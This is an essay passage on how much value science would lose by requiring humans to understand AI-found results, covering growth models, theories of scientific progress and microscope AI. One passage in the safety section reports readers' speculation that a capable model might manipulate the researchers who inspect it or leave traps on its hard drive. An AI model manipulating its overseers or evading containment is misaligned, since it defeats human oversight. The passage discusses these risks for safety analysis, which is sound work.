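Later work also supports this. Jones (2010) found in *Age and Great Invention* that people make notable inventions at an older average age than they did a century ago, and that innovators are productive for fewer years of their lives. In his 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones described a study by Hill and colleagues of researchers who change direction. It found that the further a new paper or patent is from the researchers' earlier work, the less likely it is to have a large impact, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

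This is good evidence that people can master only a shrinking share of what humanity knows. It doesn't show that understanding is the binding constraint, because none of these measures compares a shortage of understanding with a shortage of experiments, money or equipment.

People sometimes cite falling research productivity as further evidence. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the rate of growth that research produces, divided by the number of researchers. Computer chips have kept doubling in density about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose by a factor of 23 while growth stayed fairly stable or slowed.

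Bloom and colleagues show that it takes more and more research to sustain the same percentage growth, but they don't show why. Researchers may need longer to learn what is already known, as Benjamin Jones thinks. They may also have found the easiest ideas first, or need more expensive experiments to find the next ones. This decline in research productivity fits either version of the reply, so defenders can't use it to show that human understanding is what limits progress.

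### Free today, expensive later

Suppose that understanding is the bottleneck. The laboratory can test ten candidates a month, but its chemists can explain only five, so they test five. A rule against testing candidates they can't explain wouldn't change what they do now, but without it they could start to trust the model's ranking and test all ten. In that case the rule would deprive them of five tests a month, and the loss would be larger if they could explain fewer candidates.

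The rule would also cause some loss today, because people in some areas already act on results they have checked but can't explain, as doctors do when they prescribe lithium. Even a rule that only prevented future uses of this kind would take away an option that people use.

The burden of knowledge is a reason to let AI go beyond what people understand. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI may overcome human creative limits because it can bring together wide-ranging knowledge. In his 2026 talk he gave the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones that it predicted would be stable. A chemist can study one of these proposals, but a team that had to explain all of them before using any would bring back the human limit the system was meant to overcome.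 If a result combines several specialisms, perhaps no single person could explain it, and a rule requiring human understanding would have to accept a team's joint explanation.

Falling research productivity could also make the loss from the rule grow over time. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States has fallen, on average, at a rate that requires research effort to double roughly every fourteen years to keep growth steady. AI could supply much of that extra effort, but if its contributions count only once people have understood them, the effort that counts can grow no faster than people's capacity to understand.

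Defenders could respond by increasing that capacity. Ravi (2026) expects human understanding to become the bottleneck as AI produces more science, and observes that far more is invested in generating and formally verifying results than in helping people understand them. He calls for new interfaces, social norms and ways of assigning credit for this work. A requirement to understand results would give companies and universities a strong reason to pay for such tools. If the chemists' capacity rose from five explanations a month to ten, the laboratory would again lose nothing under the rule. But the tools would have to keep improving as laboratories got faster. Companies could also build them without the rule and use them wherever understanding was worth the time.

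A more ambitious defence is that bypassing human understanding would produce more results but not more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, point out that the number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by the available measures stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers, attention goes to those that are already well cited and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. More AI-generated results might make this worse.

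Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of progress they use has flaws. One measure, which looks for papers that later work cites in place of earlier ones, doesn't even count the AlphaFold paper on protein shapes as disruptive. Their argument is most convincing for theories and findings that matter because other scientists build on them. It applies much less to a drug that has passed its trials, because patients can recover whether or not scientists have absorbed the research behind it. The argument also assumes that the readers are human. AI systems that read and built on one another's results could get past the limit on human attention, although they might keep refining a flawed theory that a person would have thrown out.

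## The case that understanding is worth its cost

Some people would insist on human understanding even though they accept that society would lose real benefits by doing so. Heidari and Mohseni, a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defend this view for science. They assume that AI outdoes human scientists at their main tasks, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort, so their argument doesn't depend on mistakes that later models might not make.

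Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They think people should use its vaccines, as most would. But nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the work if the oracle went away. They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding" of the world, in the service of human ends.

### What people would keep, and why

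Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities:

- Comprehension: people can explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment: people can challenge a claim and reject it if necessary.
- Capability retention: the community can still do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

People can have the first ability without the others. Suppose an AI system works out how a new antibiotic kills bacteria and explains it clearly. A chemist who follows the explanation comprehends the result, but she can't assess it critically unless she knows enough to spot a flaw. And if nobody could have done the research without the AI, her profession has lost a capability.

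Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still be able to comprehend what AI finds, and that relying on AI too much will mainly erode the other two abilities. They cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help later understood the library less well and were worse at debugging, and they hadn't saved much time. The experiment gives some evidence about how individuals learn, but it doesn't show what would happen to a whole profession over decades.

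The understanding requirement is met once some human can explain a result. Heidari and Mohseni also want people to keep their skills and teach them to the next generation. But they accept that several specialists may each understand only part of a result, as long as the community as a whole can check and contest it.

Defenders of understanding give three reasons for valuing it. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. Many scientists would agree, but this is a weak reason to give a patient who has to wait longer for a cure.

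The instrumental reason to value understanding is that people who understand the world can anticipate and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. This seems to conflict with the assumption that AI is more accurate than people. In Gwern's account of advanced chess, human partners eventually made the program's play worse, and human scientists might do the same to a better AI scientist. Heidari and Mohseni answer that they assume only that AI is competent, not that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people want it to. AI might also become less accurate in a new domain. To rule out either problem, people need a check that doesn't rest wholly on the systems they are checking. That is a good reason to make sure some people understand, but not to require that they understand every result before anyone uses it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would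 be weaker if somebody solved alignment and could prove it.

The last reason is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni think this would matter just as much if AI were perfectly aligned. They point out that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote.

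The election analogy is a stronger argument for letting people choose than for making them understand. Voters and governments regularly rely on experts when deciding about things they couldn't explain, such as which vaccines to buy. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when we depend on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If only an AI system understood the vaccine, there would be no such person to question or hold to account.

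### When slower science costs lives

Heidari and Mohseni give four replies to the question of why funders should pay for slower, human-led science. Insisting on it would cause deaths if AI-driven science could cure a disease years sooner, and medicine already uses treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

Heidari and Mohseni first say that if clinical trials show that an AI-found treatment works, doctors can use it while scientists look for the explanation. General anaesthesia was in use for more than a century before anyone had a complete account of how it works, and doctors still prescribe lithium without one. The treatment would enter the scientific record as a verified finding, meaning that somebody has checked it by methods the scientific community accepts. It would become an understood finding once members of that community could also explain, defend and contest it.

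This makes their position much less demanding than the understanding requirement. A strict version of that requirement would have forced surgeons to operate without general anaesthesia for over a century, which is a strong argument against the strict version. For the use of treatments, Heidari and Mohseni accept something like the checking requirement and add a duty to keep looking for an explanation. A drug such as halicin would reach patients as soon as it passed its trials, so patients would lose nothing while somebody worked out the mechanism.

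Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules to keep track of what nobody understands yet. Researchers who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain it, and they should disclose when an argument relies on an unexplained finding. Funders should pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities should give credit for it. This work should start with findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect which goals people pursue. For example, an unexplained result that a hundred other papers build on would normally come before an unexplained treatment for a mild rash.

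But patients can still lose out earlier, during the research. Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers hand a task to AI only if the scientific community could still independently understand and contest the resulting claims, and would keep the skills to do so. By default, researchers would adopt a method only once they understood it well enough to judge whether it suited the problem, and they would make the final judgement on what the results mean. Suppose AI agents could finish a study alone in one week, but it would take nine weeks if researchers had to understand the methods and judge the results. Any drug that came out of the study would then start its trials eight weeks later, even if doctors were allowed to use it before anyone had explained it.

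In their second reply, Heidari and Mohseni point out that using what nobody understands also has a drawback, because people can no longer anticipate, contest and correct the consequences. If a drug begins to harm some patients, doctors who know its mechanism may be able to work out who else is at risk, instead of having to wait until more patients are harmed. This drawback is real, but it supports a rule only if people would neglect to look for the mechanism without one.

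Their third reply is that humanity's survival could depend on being able to rebuild, revise or replace the systems it relies on. This is a reason to train enough people and let them practise, but it doesn't require anybody to explain each new drug.

Finally, they concede that in an emergency speed may matter more than understanding, even in how scientists do the research. Researchers could then hand the investigation and the interpretation wholly to AI, on four conditions:

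- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the exception democratically.
- The researchers disclose it.
- The results get priority when scientists later work on explaining them.

People would still decide what the research is for.

Exceptional stakes are hard to define. Common cancers kill people every year. If those deaths are enough to qualify, the exception covers much of medical research and leaves little of the rule. If they aren't, the objection still stands for those patients. A democratic decision could also take longer than the delay it is supposed to prevent, unless a government had prepared for it. But Heidari and Mohseni are probably right that people will set understanding aside for speed whatever the rules are, and their procedure would at least make them do it openly.

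Heidari and Mohseni admit their replies don't remove the loss altogether, since money spent on explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. They say their three reasons justify the loss, but they don't say how many years of delay, or how many deaths, those reasons could outweigh. Someone who expects human-led research to give up half of all medical progress could accept all three reasons and still think the loss too great.

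### The safety argument

The rules about labelling and explaining findings would not have stopped the attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents. Microscope AI addresses that danger more directly. The case for its safety is that a model has fewer ways to cause harm if people only inspect it, and that people who understand what it has learned can notice its errors.

Comparing a microscope with a system that answers questions illustrates the first claim. A system trained to give answers that users find helpful could learn to tell them whatever has the desired effect on them. In the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post about Olah's ideas, one reader argued that a microscope is safe because it never works out what consequences its outputs will have, so it can't choose them to manipulate anyone. Olah agreed in the same discussion that agents trained by trial and reward can go wrong in many more ways than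 models trained to predict.

Other readers objected that inspection starts only after training, and that training may itself be dangerous. Developers have to train a microscope on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text, so it too learns to produce useful outputs and may differ from a question-answering system only in how people use it afterwards. One reader argued that a very capable model could be a threat even on a computer with no outside connections, because it might manipulate the researchers who study its internal numbers. This reader thought such a model might even be more dangerous than an agent, because an agent's problems could show up while it was still fairly weak.

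One reader half-jokingly considered burying the computer in a bunker, training the model on encrypted data and cutting the power before anyone looked inside, but added that a hostile model might still leave traps on the hard drive. Another proposed training a model only on an abstract game, so that it would know nothing about humans that it could use against them. Someone replied that such a model wouldn't know what causes Alzheimer's disease either. If a model is dangerous because of what it knows about the world, developers can make it safer only by giving up some of what people wanted to learn from it.

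These readers were speculating, and none pointed to a model that had deceived people in this way. But people can also mislead themselves about a harmless model. They might extract a pattern that exists only in its training data, find a convincing explanation for it, and base a treatment on that. Heidari and Mohseni cite a warning by Messeri and Crockett that AI can give scientists illusions of understanding. Doctors who prescribe an unexplained drug at least know that they are relying on tests alone, whereas a plausible but false explanation might persuade them to test less. So an explanation can't replace testing, although the understanding requirement doesn't itself include any tests.

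In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026), of the French computing institute Inria, supports the second claim, that understanding helps people notice errors. He argues that people who can follow a theory can find its errors, explain it to others, and form new hypotheses by analogy with it. He compares opaque theories to the moves of a chess engine, which players trust because the engine wins, not because they understand it.

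How much understanding adds to safety depends a great deal on how quickly and clearly mistakes show up without it. Chess players can trust an engine they don't understand because they find out within hours whether it has won. Scientists who test a catalyst also get an answer quickly. But if a treatment does its damage only after twenty years, a test won't reveal the harm in time, while someone who understands the mechanism might predict it.

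Jeannot also worries that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but eventually there would be too few experts left to evaluate and correct the AI. He presents this as a risk and has no measurements of it. Still, it explains why someone might want to protect human expertise before any shortage appears, since new experts take a long time to train.

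Better understanding of models could also make AI more dangerous. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Olah said he had asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm from faster progress. Still, the researchers' answers suggest that the tools needed for microscope AI could also help people build stronger agents.

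### Knowledge or understanding as the measure of progress

How much science loses by insisting on understanding depends partly on what scientific progress is. The philosopher Bird (2007) argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* that it is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Bird also holds that science as an institution, as distinct from the scientists in it, has this knowledge. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?*, discusses Bird's example of a Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a neglected field. A few years later Dr N. is dead, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Bird thinks the scientific community still knows what Dr N. discovered.

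If a community can know something that no living person remembers, perhaps it can also know something that an AI system has found and nobody has understood. Heidari and Mohseni say that on a knowledge-based account like Bird's, each correct new result is progress. On their own account, a result is only potential progress until people can explain, criticise and build on it.

This account comes from Dellsén (2016), who argues in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* that science makes progress precisely when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. His main example is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the random motion of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that such motion would follow if heat consists in the movement of molecules. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that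 he had too little precise information to say whether the motion he predicted was the motion others had observed. So he arguably did not know that his theory was true or that the motion it explained was real, but he plainly made progress.

Defenders of Bird could say that Einstein did at least learn that the theory would explain the motion if the theory were true and the motion real. Dellsén replies that too much would then count as progress. Fourteenth-century scholars believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Someone with a false theory of the splitting could also have known that the theory would explain it if the theory were true and the splitting real, but that wouldn't have been progress.

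Dellsén also describes knowledge that brings no progress. Births outside Berlin's hospitals rose along with the number of storks near the city, but this coincidence can't be used to explain or predict anything. If learning such facts were progress, it would make sense to organise science around collecting them. Bird can reply that such facts add only a little, as he says about counting the grains of sand on a beach, but then he must also explain what makes some knowledge matter more. Park (2017) argues in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* that Dellsén's criticisms of Bird fail, so the dispute is still open.

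I would not put a working antibiotic in the same class as the storks, even if nobody can explain it.

 

A working antibiotic lets doctors predict that an infection will clear, and prediction counts toward understanding on Dellsén's definition. Dellsén says that a person who can correctly predict the weather from a range of barometer readings partly understands it, even if she can't explain it. By the same standard, a chemist who had learned from a model how changes to a molecule affect its strength would partly understand the drug without knowing why it kills bacteria. That would not meet the understanding requirement. It is less clear whether a chemist who only reads the model's scores understands anything, because Dellsén expects people to be able to anticipate what would happen in somewhat different circumstances, and this chemist relies on the model for that.

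Dellsén has since widened his view of whose understanding matters to include doctors, policymakers and teachers. He argues that science makes progress when it makes the right sort of information available to them, and in a 2021 paper he describes progress as an increase in our potential to understand. On this view, an AI-written explanation in a public archive might count as progress before anybody had read it, as long as people could understand it if they tried. An explanation too complicated for any human would still not count.

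The choice between these accounts affects what funders should pay for. Suppose a funder can afford either a hundred new AI findings that nobody can explain, or explanations of ten earlier findings. The hundred findings look better if progress is knowledge, but the ten explanations may be better if progress is understanding. The choice also affects how much we seem to lose by requiring understanding. When a scientist has to leave a verified but unexplained result unused, Bird's account counts that as giving up progress, while Dellsén's 2016 account counts it as giving up only something that might lead to progress.

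Even so, Dellsén's account gives no reason to forbid the use of unexplained results. Dellsén thinks that promoting progress is almost as valuable as progress itself, and that collecting raw data can promote it. Unexplained AI findings could presumably do the same if they helped scientists explain something later. Both accounts also cover only how well science represents the world, so neither measures what an antibiotic is worth to a patient. The choice between them matters more in a field such as cosmology, where people have little use for a correct answer without an explanation.

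## Simple models of how much value is lost

Simple models can show what determines how much value the understanding requirement would sacrifice, but they can't establish the amount. The four models here cover how much the rule slows a single project, how much people miss when they can't study every result, how the slowest tasks limit research and whole economies, and how large a loss would be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe. The inputs to the worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

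### One project, step by step

A simple model divides the time that a research project takes without AI into three shares that add up to one: *h* is the share people spend understanding the result well enough to explain it, *c* is all other thinking, and *p* is physical and institutional work, such as growing cells or waiting for a regulator. In this model, the steps follow one another, and AI does all the thinking *S* times faster but does not speed up the physical and institutional work.

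Without the rule, the project then takes *h*/*S* + *c*/*S* + *p* of its old time. With the rule, people still have to do the understanding at human speed, so it takes *h* + *c*/*S* + *p*. Speed is one divided by time, so the share of its speed that the project keeps under the rule is

*share kept* = (*h*/*S* + *c*/*S* + *p*) / (*h* + *c*/*S* + *p*)

If a laboratory study has *h* = 0.2, *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.4, and AI thinks 100 times faster than people, the study takes 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.4 = 0.406 of its original time without the rule and 0.604 with it. The study's speed with the rule is therefore 0.406/0.604, or 67%, of its speed without the rule. The table compares this study with a mathematical proof and a long clinical trial.

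| Project | *h* | *c* | *p* | Speed-up without the rule | Speed-up with the rule | Speed kept | Extra speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.46 | 1.66 | 67% | 45% |
| Mathematical proof | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 3.26 | 3% | 2% |
| Clinical trial | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 94% | 71% |

The last column counts only the speed that AI adds. This is closer to the opportunity cost, because the project would have had its original speed without AI. The clinical trial keeps 94% of its speed but loses more than a quarter of the small speedup AI could have added.

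Once AI thinks very fast, the terms divided by *S* almost vanish and the share kept is close to *p*/(*h* + *p*). Making the AI even faster hardly changes this share, which now depends mainly on how long people take to understand the result compared with how long the physical work takes. The proof involves no physical work, so it loses nearly everything.

AI could also help people to understand faster. If an AI tutor speeds up understanding by a factor *T*, the first term below the line becomes *h*/*T*:

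*share kept* = (*h*/*S* + *c*/*S* + *p*) / (*h*/*T* + *c*/*S* + *p*)

A tutor that makes understanding four times faster raises the share kept from 67% to 89% for the laboratory study, but only from 3% to 12% for the proof. Keeping half the proof's speed would require a tutor that makes understanding about 23 times faster.

This formula leaves out a possible drawback of tutoring. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model an economy in which AI condenses existing knowledge and human brains recombine it into new ideas. Condensing makes knowledge easier to absorb, but it can also filter out information that later proves valuable. In their model, AI helps innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but in between there can be a trap where faster AI progress slows innovation. So a tutor might help chemists understand a current result but leave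 out information they could have used to find the next one.

The model also assumes that AI can think 100 times faster about a single project. Running 100 copies of a system may not achieve that if each step has to wait for the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that a lack of research inputs has usually been the bigger bottleneck, but that the difficulty of dividing up the work may matter much more if automation makes those inputs grow extremely quickly. If AI sped up thinking by a factor of only 10, there would be less speed to lose, and the proof would keep 27% of its speed instead of 3%.

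Changing two more assumptions would move the estimate in opposite directions. If AI's reasoning is harder to follow than a colleague's, *h* is larger than it used to be. Doubling the time that people need in the laboratory study cuts the share kept from 67% to about 50%. But if people could do all their explaining while the experiments run, the rule would not slow the laboratory study.

### When people can study only a few results

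AI may produce far more results than anyone can study. Suppose people can understand only a fraction *q* of them and the rest go unused. If all results were equally valuable, people would keep a fraction *q* of the value, but some research results are worth far more than others. In his 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones compares research to opening doors along a hallway. Each door takes effort to open and often leads only to a broom closet, but occasionally one leads to a palace, as with CRISPR.

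A Pareto distribution is a simple way to describe such inequality. The share of results worth more than *v* times the minimum is *v*^(−*a*), where a lower index *a* means more inequality. The best fraction *q* of results are therefore those worth more than *v* = *q*^(−1/*a*) times the minimum. In a Pareto distribution with *a* above 1, the results beyond any such cut-off are worth, on average, *v* times as much as the average result. Multiplying their number by their average value gives the share of all value that they hold:

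*share kept* = *q* × *v* = *q*^(1 − 1/*a*)

Suppose people can understand 1% of results. If *a* = 1.16, the best fifth of results account for about four fifths of the value, and the best 1% account for about 53%. If *a* = 2, the best 1% account for 10%. These indices are illustrations, not estimates of how unequal research is.

Both figures assume that people know which results are best before they understand them. If they picked 1% at random, they would keep 1% of the value on average, whatever the index. With a partly reliable ranking, they would keep a share between these extremes. For example, with *a* = 1.16, they would keep about 27% if half of the results they chose were in the best 1% and they picked the other half at random from the rest.

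An AI system could probably do the ranking best, since Jones describes GNoME as labeling doors nobody had opened. Only the looser reading of the rule lets people use a ranking they can't explain, and in this example that could account for up to half of the total value.

The best results may also be the hardest to explain. If each took ten times as long to understand as an ordinary result, people would have time to understand only the best 0.1% and would keep 39% of the value instead of 53%.

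When AI produces more, people keep a smaller share of the value but may still end up better off. Suppose AI produces 100 times as many results and people can study no more than before. With *a* = 1.16 and a perfect ranking, the share kept falls from 53% to 28%, but the total value is 100 times as large. What people understand is worth about 53 times as much as before, because they can choose the best from a much larger set. So the rule could forfeit most of the value and people could still gain enormously under it.

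### Weak links in research

A real project has many more than three steps, and a laboratory can move money towards whichever step is slow. Benjamin Jones allows for both in his 2025 paper on AI in research. In his model the effect of AI in a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, on how productive they are at those tasks, and on how strong the bottlenecks are. Leaving out constants and the effect of earlier discoveries, the rate of progress is

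*progress* = (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where *r* is how much of each task gets done and θ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, both starting at 1, and a machine becomes infinitely good at one of them. With θ = −1, progress can at most double. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress stays at 1, because only the scarcer task counts.

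Economists usually describe bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Here σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of one half. When σ is below one, output depends mainly on the scarce input.

The step-by-step model above is the case where the elasticity of substitution is one half. In that model, a project's speed is one divided by a sum, and each term in the sum is a step's share divided by that step's speed. This is a weighted harmonic average, which is what θ = −1 produces. Jones points out that Amdahl's law has the same form.

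He adds that a research team with a fixed budget will spend it where it helps most. Roughly a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks that third pays for, a team that couldn't move its money would progress 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast, and one that shifted the savings to its remaining tasks would progress (1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of those tasks, a team that shifted its savings would progress at most 1.44 times as fast.

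The team loses a larger share of its speed under the rule if it can reallocate its budget. When the laboratory study's *h*, *c* and *p* are treated as shares of spending instead of time, a team that can reallocate keeps 52% of its speed instead of 67%, because it has more to gain from fast AI.

Much larger gains become possible when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If machines account for a share *s* of spending and people keep only a fraction ρ of their current tasks, infinitely productive machines would multiply progress by

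*ceiling* = (ρ × (1 − *s*))^(−1/(1 − σ))

With *s* = 1/3 and σ = ½, Jones calculates that AI could speed up progress at most fourfold if it automated a quarter of human research tasks, and at most 225-fold if it automated 90%.

Jones doesn't model the understanding requirement, but if it is added to his formula, it lowers the possible speed far more in a field that AI could otherwise have almost fully automated. Suppose the requirement reserves for people 15% of the tasks they do today, all of which AI could otherwise have taken over. In a field where AI would have done 90% of human tasks, it now does 75%, and the ceiling on speed falls from 225 to 36, a loss of 84%. In a field where AI would have done 25%, it now does 10%, and the ceiling falls from 4 to about 2.8, a loss of 31%.

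The evidence for the value of θ is indirect. Jones cites his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was negative in every field and around −1 in the median field. But they compared teams with different people, not laboratories with better or worse machines, so the estimate may not carry over to AI.

### Weak links in the whole economy

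Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same idea to economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of tasks with an elasticity below one. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

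*gain* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = ½, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *s*), the same as in the step-by-step model. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Infinitely productive AI for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would make it 50% richer. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, that gain falls to just under 20%.

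The elasticity matters even more when AI does a larger share of the work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from Charles Jones's published article in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives 19% when σ = 0.2, but GDP would double if σ were 0.5.

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let it grow. Part of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. They choose the speed of this loop from history in two ways:

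- The slow version follows US private business since 1950, where they estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks.
- The fast version gives the whole economy the pace of the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

In the slow version, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible in practice, and here it means that growth in the model speeds up without limit.

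Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself, which Jones and Tonetti approximate by

Φ ≈ (*human improvement* + *automation rate*/(1 − σ)) / *initial growth of output*

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. In the slow version, people improve by 0.5% a year, the share of tasks they still perform shrinks by 1.7% a year, and output grows by 3% a year, so Φ is close to 1. In the fast version, that share shrinks by 4% a year and Φ is about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3 in the slow version, and growth would explode there too.

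Jones and Tonetti also simulate economies in which machines can never do 3% of the tasks. If human understanding became a compulsory step in all production and research, it might act as a permanent weak link of this kind. Growth would then eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In the slow version, the weak link makes no visible difference for 75 years, but in the fast version it determines whether growth explodes within four decades. The loss from the rule within people's lifetimes could therefore be small or enormous, depending on which version is closer to the truth.

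Neither version is a very reliable forecast. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the figure of 3.6 points for private business drops to 0.1.

The results have also changed quickly. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February version in which explosive growth came after a delay of 75 years. The March version, labelled preliminary, produced the results above. In slides Charles Jones showed in May, growth in the fast version, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13%.

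Over a shorter period, most of the gains may come from outside research. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, set σ at one half and look only as far as 2030. In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI. Faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three, because physical tasks still hold research back. They call this figure a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. If they are roughly right, a rule that covered only scientific findings would forgo little of the GDP gain by 2030, but one that also required people to understand every contract review or piece of code could forgo much more.

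### Are the bottlenecks too rigid?

Critics of these simulations mostly accept that weak links matter, but doubt that they will stay weak for so long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding back the rest. Coey suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human labour force. Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from the past 40 years will still apply with AI, which might, for example, make it easier for scientists to find and recombine earlier work.

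The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The weak links remaining after that would be things like energy supply.

Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and some economists have built one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.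 *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that in the long run, even when tasks are complements, the spread of automation can outweigh the drag from tasks not yet automated, until machines do everything.

Defenders of weak links reply that automation may itself run into bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several. AI agents may help with only some parts of AI research, which leaves human labour scarce. Laboratories also need data, as well as computing power for experiments and training, so adding AI researchers may achieve less and less. Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks are nested. Even if AI speeds up research on solar cells tenfold, living standards depend more on the areas where progress is slow.

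The critics seem right that the assumed pace of automation is the weakest part of the simulations, since it is based on history that mostly predates capable AI. But they haven't shown that general-purpose robots will arrive as soon as Bayesian Investor predicts, and experience with self-driving cars, which Charles Jones mentions, is a reason to be cautious about that prediction.

The stronger the critics' case, the more value is lost by requiring human understanding, because understanding would be the bottleneck once the others were gone. Anyone who expects explosive growth should therefore expect the requirement to sacrifice a lot of value, unless they think tutoring will make people understand much faster.

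### How much loss is worth accepting

A large loss might still be worth bearing if it bought enough safety. Let the future be worth 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without the rule and 2% with it, and that the rule permanently costs a fraction *L* of the future's value. The expected value is 0.90 without the rule and 0.98 × (1 − *L*) with it. The rule pays if

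*L* < 1 − 0.90/0.98 ≈ 8%

The result depends heavily on how much the rule reduces the risk. If the rule cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, perhaps because rivals kept using agents, it would be worthwhile only if the loss were below about 1%.

This *L* is a share of everything valuable about the future, not only of what AI adds. If AI accounted for half of that value, the rule would break even when it forfeited about 16% of AI's benefits. In the laboratory study above, 55% of the speed that AI adds is lost. If all of science were like that study, and value rose in proportion to speed, the rule would forfeit more than the break-even share.

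This expected-value calculation treats each extra unit of income as equally important. Charles Jones instead bases the trade-off on what people pay to avoid dying. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average US output per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. An eight-point reduction in risk would be worth eight times as much by the same reckoning, although a value taken from small risks may not scale up that far. The rule looks much better by this measure than by the 8% break-even, largely because people who are already rich gain less from another dollar than from staying alive. Jones notes that his calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be.

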